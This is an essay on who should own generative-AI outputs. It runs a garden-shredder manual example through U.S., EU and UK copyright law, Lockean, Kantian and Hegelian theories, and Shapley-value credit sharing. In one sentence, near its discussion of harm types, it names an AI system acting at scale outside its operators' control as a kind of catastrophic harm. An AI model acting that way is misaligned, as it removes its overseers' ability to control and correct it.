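# Justifications for Owning AI Outputs and Their Effect on Incentives for Safe AI Development

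## What it means to own an AI output, and what the law says now

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music, computer code and designs in response to instructions. Most legal systems give a person who writes a text or draws a picture the right to stop others from copying it. Lawmakers, courts and scholars disagree about who should hold that right when an AI system produces the work. It could go to the company that trained the AI model, the company that sells a product built on the model, the person who typed the instruction, the AI system itself, or no one. The answer may affect safety as well as money, because a standard argument for ownership is that it changes what people invest in, and AI companies choose how much to invest in making their systems safe.

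Suppose a firm that sells garden shredders subscribes to a document-writing product, whose maker pays another company for access to its language model. An employee of the shredder firm types in the specifications for a new machine, asks for a manual and prints the result. The manual gives the steps for clearing a jam in the wrong order, so anyone who follows them reaches into the blades before pulling the plug. A customer loses two fingers this way. Meanwhile, a rival copies the manual word for word and includes it with its own similar shredder. Who may stop the rival from using the manual, and who must compensate the customer?

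An *output* is anything an AI system produces in response to an instruction. The shredder firm is the *user*, the person or firm that gives the instruction and receives the output. The company that offers the document-writing product is the *deployer*, and the company that trained the model is the *developer*. The manual is a *raw output* because nobody at the firm edited or rearranged it.

*Title* to an AI output is legal ownership of it, chiefly the right to stop others, such as a rival, from copying it. For a manual, title takes the form of *copyright*, which covers the particular words, pictures or code in which an author expresses something, but not the facts and ideas behind them. Copyright arises automatically when an author creates a work. A *patent* covers an invention, such as a new kind of blade guard, and an inventor must apply to a patent office to get one. Work that no one owns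 is in the *public domain*, and anyone may copy it.

Paying the customer is a matter of *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm caused to someone else. Under *strict* liability, a party pays whether or not it was careless, while under *negligence* it pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

Who owns the manual and who is liable for its mistake are separate questions. If the firm's own engineer had written the manual and made the same mistake, the firm would hold the copyright and could sue the rival, but this would not help the customer. If no one owned the text, the rival could copy it freely, but the customer's product liability claim would still start from the firm having printed and packed the manual and sold the shredder. The rival's own customers, who get the same wrong steps in their boxes, could bring a claim against the rival even though it never owned the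 text. Copyright also protects a manual with a dangerous mistake in the same way as a correct one.

Ownership could still affect safety, but only through further steps, any of which could fail. It might attract more investment in AI, and some of that money might go to safety, or all of it might go to faster development. Courts or legislatures might decide that whoever benefits from owning an output should also be liable for the harm it causes. Liability, whoever bears it, might lead companies to spend more on *care*, meaning measures to reduce the chance or size of harm, such as safety training, testing, monitoring or human review. At the shredder firm, care would have meant having an engineer read page six.

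The harms at issue range from ordinary errors to catastrophes. The wrong order of steps in a manual is an ordinary error, which nobody intended and a competent reader could have caught. Misuse occurs when a person sets out to get a system's help with a fraud or an attack on a computer network. Catastrophic harm would occur if an AI system helped someone build a weapon able to kill very large numbers of people, or acted on a large scale outside its operators' control. Ownership fits ordinary errors best, because a firm wants to own its manual, while it is hard to imagine anyone claiming title to an output that caused a catastrophe.

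Philosophers and lawyers have given three main reasons for ownership of creative work. The *labor rationale* holds that people own what they make because they worked on it. The *personality rationale* holds that a work belongs to its author because it expresses who the author is. The *incentive rationale* holds that ownership is justified when it leads to useful work that no one would otherwise make or bring to market. Courts and copyright offices seldom argue in those terms, but the law as of December 2026 shows traces of all three.

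### The human author in American law

The U.S. Constitution lets Congress give "Authors" exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time, and the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", but neither defines an author. American courts have considered copyright claims over a monkey's photographs of itself, a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings, and a living garden. None of these works received copyright protection without a human author.

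Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the case that tested the rule on AI. He had built a system he called the Creativity Machine, and in May 2019 he applied to the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, to register a picture it had made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the form he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The office refused, Thaler sued, and he lost in the trial court in 2023. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025, and the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) is now the leading American decision on machine authorship. (Shira Perlmutter was the head of the Copyright Office.)

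The judges argued that the provisions of the Copyright Act, taken together, make sense only if an author is a human being. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, which implies that authors can own property. Protection lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and certain rights pass at death to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Transfers need a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act describes machines, by contrast, as tools that have owners and need repair. The court did not treat any one of these traits as essential to authorship, and it cited nineteenth-century American law, which recognized married women as authors but barred them from owning the copyrights, as a reason not to read any single provision too strictly.

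Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee. Under the rule on works made for hire, an employer counts as the author of what an employee writes on the job. The court replied that employers are "considered" the author under the statute, which means that a copyright that began with a human's work is transferred to them, and the machine had no copyright to transfer.

Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage people who build and run AI systems. The court answered that copyright exists to get works made for the public's benefit, that machines "do not respond to economic incentives", and that the people who use them can still claim what they themselves create. The judges allowed that engineers might one day build machines that do respond to incentives, mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left the matter to Congress. They did not consider how much AI work would go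 unmade or unsold if raw outputs had no owner, so their economic argument is weaker than their reading of the statute.

Thaler also argued in court that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges held that he had waived this argument by not raising it before the Copyright Office. They left open when a person who uses AI becomes the author of what it produces, and whether the Constitution, as opposed to the statute, requires a human author. Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on 2 March 2026. This leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling standing but does not endorse it.

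Under patent law, too, an inventor must be human. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, held this in 2022 in another of Thaler's suits, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion under British law in 2023.

### How much a prompt counts for

The shredder firm's case differs from Thaler's because one of its employees told the system what to write. For most AI outputs, the main question is whether such an instruction, or *prompt*, makes the person who typed it an author. Part 2 of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) gives the fullest official answer. It concludes that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone do not make a user the output's author.

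The Copyright Office started from the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. It argued that a prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system then determines how to express them. The office relied on cases about joint authorship between people. Under those cases, a client who gives an artist detailed directions does not control how the artist carries them out, and so does not become an author unless the artist merely transcribes them.

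To illustrate the gap, the office ran an experiment on Gemini, Google's chatbot. Its prompt asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and specified the lighting, focus and framing. The image had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the finely detailed wood the prompt had asked for. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, coloring and pose, which the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

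Many users revise a prompt dozens or hundreds of times, and some commenters told the Copyright Office that this should count toward authorship. One compared such a user to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the image is right. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the same user to someone spinning a roulette wheel. The office agreed with the Guild, reasoning that each new prompt gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. It also found the user's effort irrelevant, since American copyright protects original authorship and not "sweat of the brow". The labor rationale for ownership therefore fails under American copyright law, whatever its philosophical merits.

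Comparisons between AI users and artists who work with chance were harder for the Copyright Office to answer. Jackson Pollock did not decide where each drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera does not decide when an animal will walk into the frame. The office replied that Pollock chose the colors, layers and texture and carried out those choices with his own body, and that the photographer sets the angle, location, speed and exposure. On this account, copyright depends on the degree of human control, and an unpredictable result does not rule it out.

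The line between photographer and prompter is defensible but less firm than it looks. A fixed camera in a forest leaves nearly everything a viewer will care about to chance, while a long prompt can settle subject, style and composition. Treating the photographer as an author and the prompter as a client assumes that the AI system fills in details more as another artist would than as a camera's optics do. The office acknowledged that this depends on the technology. It said that systems that gave users enough control over the expression might call for a different conclusion, and that further automation might strengthen the present one.

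The office still accepts that AI users can own any writing or drawing of theirs that remains perceptible in the output, their creative selection and arrangement of generated material, and their creative changes to it. It has registered hundreds of works on that basis, and applicants must disclose any AI material that is more than trivial. The best-known example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images generated by Midjourney. In February 2023 the office limited the book's registration to the human-written text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, excluding the images themselves.

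On that reading, the firm owns very little of the shredder manual. If a designer at the firm had added photographs or rewritten the warnings, the firm would own those parts, and perhaps the layout. The generated paragraphs would be in the public domain, and the rival could go on copying page six, including its mistake.

Courts may give weight to the office's expertise but need not adopt its reading of the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (updated 17 November 2026). The office's refusals still matter in practice because American law generally requires an owner to register a work before suing over a copy.

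### The lawsuits that may move the line

Jason Allen is asking a court to reject the office's reading. He made the image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with more than 600 prompts to Midjourney, refined it in Photoshop, and won an art prize at a state fair. In September 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register the image because Allen would not identify and give up his claim to the parts the AI system had generated. He sued in federal court in Colorado a year later. According to Law360's case page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he argued in August 2025 that his use of the system was like a photographer's use of a camera. The U.S. Copyright Office responded on 16 January 2026 with *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which it also asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial.

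According to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), an article on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, Allen argued that the Copyright Office applies a double standard, letting photographers keep their copyright when chance plays a part in the picture but requiring AI users to show precise control. The government answered that his prompts were ideas, which Midjourney turned into expression, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work at any time by disclaiming the rest. Judge William Martinez would probably be the first to decide how much human direction is enough for copyright. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, updated in November 2026, described motions from both sides but no ruling.

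A newer suit may be harder for the office to defend. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render the photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The office refused to register the result in December 2023 because it found that the AI system had determined how to combine the two images, and Sahni sued in California on 8 May 2026. His photograph is plainly a human work and is still visible in the result. As IP & Media Law Updates noted, it is hard to say which part he should disclaim.

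Both men are suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, so a win might only send the application back for a closer look at the facts. Even a sweeping victory for Allen would do little to help the shredder firm, because he can point to hundreds of prompts and his own retouching, while the firm can point only to one request from one employee.

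### The European test and the British exception

To be original enough for copyright in the European Union, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation and express the author's free and creative choices. The Court of Justice of the EU developed this standard, which is closer to the personality rationale than to the other two. EU law makes no special provision for works without a human author. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares the systems, concludes that wholly AI-generated outputs are unlikely to qualify. As in the United States, an output may still qualify if the user adds their own creative choices. Some Chinese courts have gone further and protected images that users generated with prompts.

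Britain inherited the same test from EU law, but it also has an older rule that protects works with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Protection lasts fifty years. Lord Young, the minister in charge of the bill, told Parliament that the aim was to let people invest in artificial intelligence with confidence, a justification based almost entirely on incentives. The drafters also had weather maps and statistical data in mind.

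With a chatbot, the phrase about "arrangements" might describe the developer, who arranged for the model to exist, the deployer, who arranged for the product, or the user, who asked for the text. The UK government considers the author to be, in most cases, the person who entered the prompt. On that view, the shredder company would own the manual in Britain, though it could not own it in the United States.

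Section 9(3) covers works that have no human author, but it applies only to original works, and an original work must now bear its author's personal touch. Some lawyers have wondered whether any work could meet both conditions. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that the section never applies, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but it concedes that the meaning of "original" here is unclear without case law.

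Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government asked the public whether to keep the rule, as part of a wider consultation on copyright and AI. Fewer than half of the 11,520 responses addressed this question. Among the online respondents who did, 78% opposed keeping the protection as it stands. A large turnout from the creative industries partly explains that figure, but AI companies did little to defend the rule either. OpenAI, which says it claims no copyright in what its systems generate, said that repeal would not affect it.

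In its report of 18 March 2026, the government proposed to keep monitoring how people use the protection in section 9(3) and to remove it unless evidence of its value appears. Its reasons were economic. Computer-generated works were difficult and costly to produce in the 1980s and are now cheap, so the case for rewarding their production has weakened, and the consultation found very little evidence that anyone relies on the section. Works that people make with AI assistance would stay protected. Section 9(3) remains law until legislation removes it.

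Some wholly generated material would also still have an owner after repeal. British law gives producers a separate copyright in films and sound recordings to reward their investment. It doesn't require human creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of a song. If the shredder firm had its AI product make an instructional video as well as a manual, repeal would end the firm's ownership of the manual's text, but the firm could still stop the rival from copying the video, even if the video showed the same wrong steps.

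## The labor rationale: ownership as a reward for work

Many people find it unfair that American copyright gives no credit for effort. The classic argument for their view comes from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke wanted to explain how a person could, without everyone's consent, come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone in common.

### Locke's argument and Nozick's objection

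Locke began with the claim that people own themselves and therefore own their labor. When they take something out of its natural state, by gathering acorns or plowing a field, they mix their labor with it and so join something they own to something no one owns. Others have no right to that labor, so they lose any right to the thing that now contains it. A little labor is enough. Gatherers own the acorns as soon as they pick them up, and anyone who fills a pitcher at a public fountain owns the water in it.

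Locke set two limits on what people may take. They must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone who drinks from a river leaves a whole river for the next person. They must also take no more than they can use before it spoils, and anyone who lets fruit rot has taken a neighbor's share. Locke thought money loosened the second limit, because people agreed to accept durable metal in exchange for goods that spoil.

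In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted the step about mixing. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly, comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. Mixing what one owns with something unowned might as easily be a way of losing what one owns. Nozick considered the alternative argument that labor improves things and people deserve the value they create, but then it is unclear why they should own the whole object rather than only the value they added. He also wondered whether people who made things without effort, like the cartoon characters in *The Yellow Submarine* who leave flowers wherever they go, would have a weaker claim to them.

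The legal scholar Justin Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, distinguished two versions of the labor argument that answer this last question differently. In one, labor deserves a reward because it is unpleasant and people would rather avoid it. In the other, it deserves a reward because it produces something of value to others, whether or not the worker enjoyed it. With AI, a person can produce something valuable with little unpleasant work. The shredder firm's employee spent perhaps a minute requesting the manual and suffered no hardship, yet the firm got a document it would otherwise have paid a technical writer to produce.

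### Why the argument seems to suit ideas better than land

Hughes argued that Locke's theory of property fits ideas better than it fits land. Only one farmer can plow a given field, and a crowded country no longer has enough good land for everyone else, but any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Copyright also leaves the ideas in a work free for others to use. A new idea can even add to the common stock. A new computer language, for example, lets people write programs they could not have written before.

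Nozick argued that a patent does not deprive others of anything they would have had, since the invention would not exist without the inventor. He made an exception for people who later invent the same thing independently. He suggested that a patent should last about as long as someone else would have taken to come up with the invention.

Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, replied that such arguments make Locke's first limit too easy to meet. Owning an expression takes nothing out of the common stock only because the stock has been defined to contain ideas and not expressions. The argument also assumes that people have no claim to use works they did not make. Lambrecht cited a counterexample from the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, about comic artists who parodied Mickey Mouse to challenge Disney's hold on popular culture. They were barred from distributing the parody,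 and another mouse would not have been "as good" for their purpose.

None of these writers had AI in mind, so we can only infer how their limits would apply to raw outputs. The limit on leaving enough for others looks easy to meet, because the rival could have typed its own request and received a manual of similar quality. But for the same reason, under Nozick's rule of thumb for patents, the firm's ownership should last only about as long as a competitor needs to write a prompt.

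Scale is a bigger difficulty. Hughes observed that Locke's system works partly because people can only do so much, which naturally limits what each can take. A firm that generated a million versions of its manual and claimed them all would face no such limit, and would be claiming text that nobody at the firm had read or would ever use. Locke's rule against waste seems to count against that claim, even though unused files do not rot as fruit does.

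### Whose labor is in the manual

Locke observed that a loaf of bread depends on the work of the plowman and the baker, and also of whoever trained the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plow. He used the example to show that labor accounts for most of the value of bread, and did not try to divide the loaf among these workers. An AI output has more contributors. The most obvious is the AI system, but Mazzi (2026), in *Post-Human Creativity and the Evaluation of Intellectual Property Justifications*, argues that algorithms do not labor in any meaningful sense, because they exert no will and feel no effort. Mazzi also considers it deeply ambiguous how to divide the credit among programmers, data curators and users.

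The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, an essay from the time of the 2023 Hollywood strikes, makes the case in Locke's terms that authors whose works were used to train AI should own part of its output. Developers copied works that these authors had made and owned, and the systems could not produce what they do without them. The output therefore mixes the authors' labor with the programmers', so the two groups should share ownership. The essay rejects the objection that authors consented by posting their work online, because hardly any of them could have known then that companies would use it this way.

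Another objection is that human students also learn from other people's writing, and nobody thinks a teacher owns part of what a student later writes. The essay replies that an AI system's output is wholly determined by what went into it, while people are spontaneous. This reply is weak because an output also depends on the prompt, the developer's later training and chance, and it is hard to maintain that today's systems add nothing to their sources.

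Payment may be the difference that matters between toolmakers and people whose work became training data. A toolmaker has no claim on the loaf because the farmer bought the plow. Locke did not put it that way, but he did count the turf his servant had cut as his own. Most people whose work became training data sold nothing to the developers, so no payment has settled their claim. The claim is weaker when each person's contribution is tiny. One technical writer's old manual, among the billions of pages used to train a large model, is much like the can of tomato juice that Nozick imagined pouring into the sea.

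An AI developer's staff wrote the software, chose and cleaned the data, and trained the model over months. *New Ownership Hierarchy for AI Creations* (Zur, 2024) proposes giving whoever created the system a new and weaker kind of right in AI-generated works, as compensation for the money and labor invested. Compensation for money belongs to the incentive rationale, since capital isn't labor. Compensation for labor is harder to justify because the staff worked on the model, which the company already controls and sells access to, and not on a particular output such as a shredder manual. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars thereby owns the planet, and a developer that claimed every output of its model would be making a similar leap.

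Wages may also have paid for this work already. If Locke was right that the turf a servant cuts belongs to the master, the staff's claim passed to their employer when it paid them. Tang (2025), in *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, describes how copyright law similarly moves creative work from individuals to firms on a large scale, through rules such as work for hire, and argues that the interests of the two are often opposed. Wages therefore show who holds the claim, but not that the reward was fair. A company that appeals to the labor rationale is relying on labor it bought from others.

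**The deployer**, the company behind the document-writing product, chose a model, wrote its standing instructions for laying out a manual, and tested the results. This work may be more visible in the manual than the developer's, particularly if the product supplied a template for the warnings. But the same work goes into every customer's documents, and the subscription pays for it. The deployer's claim is strongest when the product is built for one narrow purpose and its design determines most of the output.

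The user's best argument for owning an AI output comes from Locke's example of gathering acorns. If picking up an acorn is enough labor to own it, then so is typing a sentence, and the user also selects the text from a vast range of possible texts and puts it to use. But Locke's acorns grew wild, while a language model is more like an orchard that someone planted, where the user is a visitor who paid to pick. Paying visitors own their apples because of an agreement with the orchard's owner. The user's agreement with the deployer cannot give away whatever the people who wrote the training data are owed.

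The small amount of work involved also weakens the user's claim. Hughes thought that executing an idea always seems to involve labor, while having the idea sometimes does not. The employee had the idea of a manual and left the execution to the system. Jason Allen, who wrote 600 prompts and retouched the result, has a far better labor claim than the shredder firm, whatever a court decides about his copyright.

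If payment settles labor claims, the staff, developer and deployer have no claim left, because each has been paid by the next party in the chain. That leaves a weak claim for the firm that asked for the manual and an unpaid claim for the people whose writing the model was trained on.

### Measuring each party's share

Dividing credit for a joint work is an old problem. Hughes recounts *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, in which a film copied part of a play. Experts credited the film's success to its stars, and the courts gave the playwright's side a fifth of the profits. Judge Learned Hand admitted that, strictly speaking, the problem was "insoluble".

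Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed a method for AI based on the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a joint venture. The idea is to imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and to write down how much each adds on arrival. A party's share is the average of those additions. With n parties, and v(S) standing for what a group S can earn by itself, the share of party i is

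share of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. This is the only rule that distributes the whole total, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives consistent results when ventures are added together.

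Suppose a developer can earn 60 with a model trained on author A's data, 40 with B's, 80 with both, and nothing without data from either author. Suppose also that no group earns anything without the developer, as Wang and colleagues assume when they include the developer in the calculation.

| Order of arrival | Developer adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | 0 | 60 | 20 |
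| Developer, B, A | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A, developer, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, B, developer | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, developer, A | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B, A, developer | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **43.3** | **23.3** | **13.3** |

The shares add up to 80, apart from rounding. A simpler method would pay each party whatever would be lost if it left, but those losses are 80, 40 and 20, which add up to 140, more than the 80 available. That method also fails when two authors have nearly identical data. Removing either one changes little, so both get almost nothing, even if the model would be much worse if both were removed.

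A party's Shapley value depends on how much its participation adds to the total, not on how much work it did. If the user is added as a fourth party, because no output appears until someone asks for it, the formula gives the developer 28.3, the user 28.3, A 15 and B 8.3. The user, an employee who typed one sentence, earns as much as the company that spent months building the model, because the total is zero without either of them. This fits the version of Locke in which people deserve the value they add, but it doesn't support the view that effort should count.

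Nobody knows what a company would have earned with a model trained on half its data, so Wang and colleagues base v instead on how likely a model trained on each combination of sources would be to produce the same output. In one test, they trained an image model without the paintings of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained further versions on different combinations of the four. The painter whose style an image resembled got the largest share. In a test on text, a collection of medical abstracts received the most credit for a passage of medical writing, and proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

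When Wang and colleagues asked for logos by Coca-Cola and DHL, whose designs were not in the data of any of the four brands they were tracking, the four brands received nearly equal shares. The researchers read this as a sign that the method does not favor anyone unfairly. But the shares always add up to one, so four brands that had contributed almost nothing would still split whatever money the developer had set aside.

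The method also takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a trained model for every combination of sources, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners, and they acknowledge that an owner could inflate its share by submitting copies of the same data. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) offers estimates without retraining, but only for models that predict a known answer. It lists the computation needed for retraining and the choice of what to measure as unsolved problems for generative systems.

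Later work has widened the set of contributors. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, included base models, prompts and the effort of people who tune and combine models. They asked 100 volunteers to divide the credit for generated images. For one stage of making one image, the volunteers gave 62% of the credit to the builder's effort, and their method gave it 64%. The volunteers were interested in art and AI, and the study covered only a few styles, but the answers suggest that the labor rationale matches how people think about credit.

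Some companies now pay on related principles. In May 2026, Parallel, a startup that runs web searches for AI agents, launched Index, which pays website owners by an estimated Shapley value when agents use their pages. Index covers pages that an agent consults during a task, where the source is easy to identify, but not the works a model learned from. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has taken the first license under a collective scheme that takes into account how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licenses will never reach most of the content in training data, because the largest developers sign them with the largest rightholders, and it calls for a collective payment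 instead.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep creators' sales going, or they will leave and take their data with them. If it shares its AI revenue with them, it can raise the price of creators' work until nobody buys from the weaker creator. That creator stays on as a supplier of data, and their only income is payment for past work. Both creators end up better off, but consumers end up worse off.

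The economist Joshua Gans would compensate creators for their losses rather than their contributions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, Gans proposes that creators recover lost profits above a threshold, measured against what they would have earned if the AI had never existed. This resembles Nozick's version of Locke's first limit, which allows people to take things if they compensate those they make worse off. But Nozick explicitly excluded losses from competition, so his rule would give nothing to an illustrator whose customers had switched to AI.

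All of these schemes divide money without changing who owns the outputs. An author who receives a sixth of the revenue, as B does in the example, could not stop the rival from copying the manual, and a developer could pay that share even if the manual were in the public domain. Someone who accepts the labor rationale could therefore support paying people whose work was used as training data without supporting anyone's ownership of outputs.

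### Losses, safety work and the duty not to harm

If people deserve the gains from their work in proportion to what they contributed, it seems they deserve the losses too. The Shapley formula can divide a cost as easily as a profit. Wang and colleagues, however, replace any negative share with zero, so the owner of the parliamentary proceedings would never pay for making an output worse. An obvious practical reason is that few authors would join a scheme that might charge them.

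There is also a moral reason, though it goes beyond Locke. Contributing to a good result may be enough to deserve part of it, but deserving part of a loss seems to require some chance to foresee and prevent it. A technical writer whose old manual ended up in the training data had no such chance, even if that manual listed the steps in the wrong order. The developer, the deployer and the firm all did. The argument from symmetry is strongest against the firm. If it claims to own the text because its work made it, it can hardly blame page six on someone else's work.

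Whether safety work earns a share of ownership depends on the version of the labor argument. If people earn ownership by mixing their labor with a thing, safety training counts as much as any other staff work, because it changes the system's output. If labor earns its reward by being unpleasant, people who spend their days testing a system for dangerous answers have a strong claim. The value-added version, as Hughes describes it, rewards value "beyond what morality requires the laborer to produce", and a company arguably owes it to others to keep its product from injuring them. On that reading, a firm earns nothing by having an engineer check the manual, since it should have done so anyway, but it might earn something by developing a test and giving it to the whole industry.

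A Shapley calculation can give safety work no credit. For example, a product team might build a system that brings in 80 and causes 30 in damage, while a safety team prevents the damage but cannot sell anything by itself. If the calculation counts only revenue, the product team gets 80 and the safety team gets nothing. If it also subtracts the damage, the product team is worth 50 alone and the two teams are worth 80 together, so the product team gets 65 and the safety team gets 15. The safety team does the same work in both cases, but it gets a share only if the calculation includes the harm, which in practice depends on whether the company has to pay for it. Royalties on outputs would not reward the best safety work in either case, because nobody pays a royalty on an output that a system declined to produce.

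Locke's limits protect people's access to resources, not their physical safety. He writes that someone who takes land and leaves plenty does so without "Injury to any Body", but the injury he means is being left without land or water. Nozick's version is narrower and protects only people who can no longer use what someone else has taken. It can restrict an owner long after the taking. If every other water hole in a desert dries up, for example, the last owner may not charge whatever he likes. But it does not cover an owner who sells contaminated water.

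In an earlier chapter, Locke does include a duty not to harm others in the law of nature, which binds people before there is any government. Zemer's *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean* places a no-harm principle beside the two limits in its account of Lockean copyright. One could fairly infer that a title earned by labor never includes a right to use the thing dangerously, but that restriction would come from the duty, and the title would add nothing to it. Locke's law of nature binds people whether or not they own anything, so the shredder firm would owe its customer a correct manual even if no one owned the text.

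## The personality rationale: ownership as an extension of the author

Locke separated ownership from the duty not to harm others. One version of the personality rationale ties ownership more closely to responsibility by treating the author as the person who speaks through a work and answers for it. Other versions treat a work as an expression of someone's will, or as a possession so close to a person that losing it would damage them. None of these ideas had to account for fluent text that no person had put into words.

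### Kant on books as speech

Printers in eighteenth-century Germany often reissued popular books without permission, including the philosopher Immanuel Kant's. In *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (1785), Kant argued that this was wrong because a book is a speech that its author makes to the public. The publisher delivers the speech in the author's name, as an agent does business for a client. A printer who reissues the book without permission acts as an agent whom nobody appointed, and so owes the profits, and compensation for any loss, to the author or the authorized publisher.

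Kant based this on the author's responsibility for the speech, not on property in the text. Buyers own their copies completely and may burn them in front of the author, but owning a thing never gives anyone the right to make another person do something. Publishing requires such a right, because the publisher commits the author to acknowledge the speech and answer for it, and so can tell the public "I answer for nothing."

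Kant's argument covers only writing. He thought paintings and engravings were things, not speech, so anyone who lawfully owned a copy could reproduce it and sell the results. He also allowed unauthorized translations, and thorough rewritings under another person's name, because these were no longer the same speech.

Few jurists adopted Kant's theory. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)*, explains that the next generation of writers made their living from their books and wanted their claims to have the moral standing of property. In 1907 the jurist Josef Kohler dismissed Kant's idea as the product of "a wholly unjuristic mind".

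Kant's account supports the shredder firm more than one might expect. In a 1797 restatement, he defined the author as whoever "speaks to the public in his own name", and the firm did that when it packed the manual under its own brand. But Kant probably assumed that the speaker had also composed the speech. He objected to copyists because they knew they were delivering someone else's words, and the rival can reply that the words on page six weren't the firm's either.

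### Hegel, Radin and Hughes on works as property

G. W. F. Hegel, who taught in Berlin a generation later, did treat creative works as property. In *Philosophy of Right*, he argues that property is the first form in which a person's freedom becomes real. People make things theirs by putting their will into them, since things have no will of their own. Other people must be able to recognize the claim, so a person has to take possession of a thing by seizing, shaping or marking it, not just want it.

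These conditions are easy to meet, and a user may meet them by saving an output and putting a name on the cover, but that shows only that the firm owns its own copies of the manual. Hegel treated the power to reproduce a book as a separate asset, which authors may keep when they sell copies because it is their own means of expression. A firm that did not choose the words can hardly call them its own means of expression.

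Hegel was also less sure about authors' rights than the people who cite him. He found no precise principle for how much a person must change someone else's material to make it their own, and he left plagiarism to writers' sense of honor. Schroeder argues in *Unnatural Rights* that Hegel's theory supports a minimal system of private property but cannot show that a state must recognize intellectual property. In Schroeder's reading, the theory does explain how creative works can count as property if a state decides to protect them.

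The legal scholar Margaret Radin (1982) shifted the argument from will to attachment in *Property and Personhood*. She compared a wedding ring in a jeweler's stock with one on the hand of a loving wearer. Insurance can make up for the theft of the jeweler's ring, but perhaps no amount of money can make up for the theft of the wearer's. She called the jeweler's ring *fungible* property, which its owner holds only for its value, and the wearer's ring *personal* property, which has become part of who that person is. Radin thought personal property deserved stronger protection, unless a moral consensus regards the attachment as unhealthy, as with a shoe fetishist's. On her test, the shredder manual is plainly fungible because the firm could replace it in a minute. Most manuals that people write themselves are fungible too.

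Hughes applied the idea to creative work. *Recovering Personality in Copyright’s Originality Inquiry*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, recounts his observation that a ring exists before its wearer becomes attached to it, while a poem exists because of its author's personality and reflects it from the start. He also thought that paying for a work recognizes its author as a person in a way that praise does not. Some protected works carry little personality, but Hughes defended protecting them because the system of protection as a whole produces a net gain in personality. That defense is hard to extend to raw AI outputs, which an AI system can produce by the million with hardly any personality in them.

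### Moral rights and the human author

If a work is part of its author, selling it should not end the connection between them. *Moral rights* protect that connection. They include the right of attribution, which lets authors insist on credit, and the right of integrity, which lets them object to distortions of their work. Both rights fit Kant's account, because a publisher who leaves off the author's name hides who is speaking, and one who alters the text makes the author say something else. Kant thought the public could compel a publisher to correct a mutilated edition of a dead author's book. Moral rights also fit Hegel's distinction between the products of a person's skill, which they may sell, and their personality, which nobody can give away.

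Moral rights are stronger in Europe than in the United States, which formally adopted them only in 1989 and limits them to works of visual art. An American technical writer would therefore have no moral rights in a manual, even after writing every word of it.

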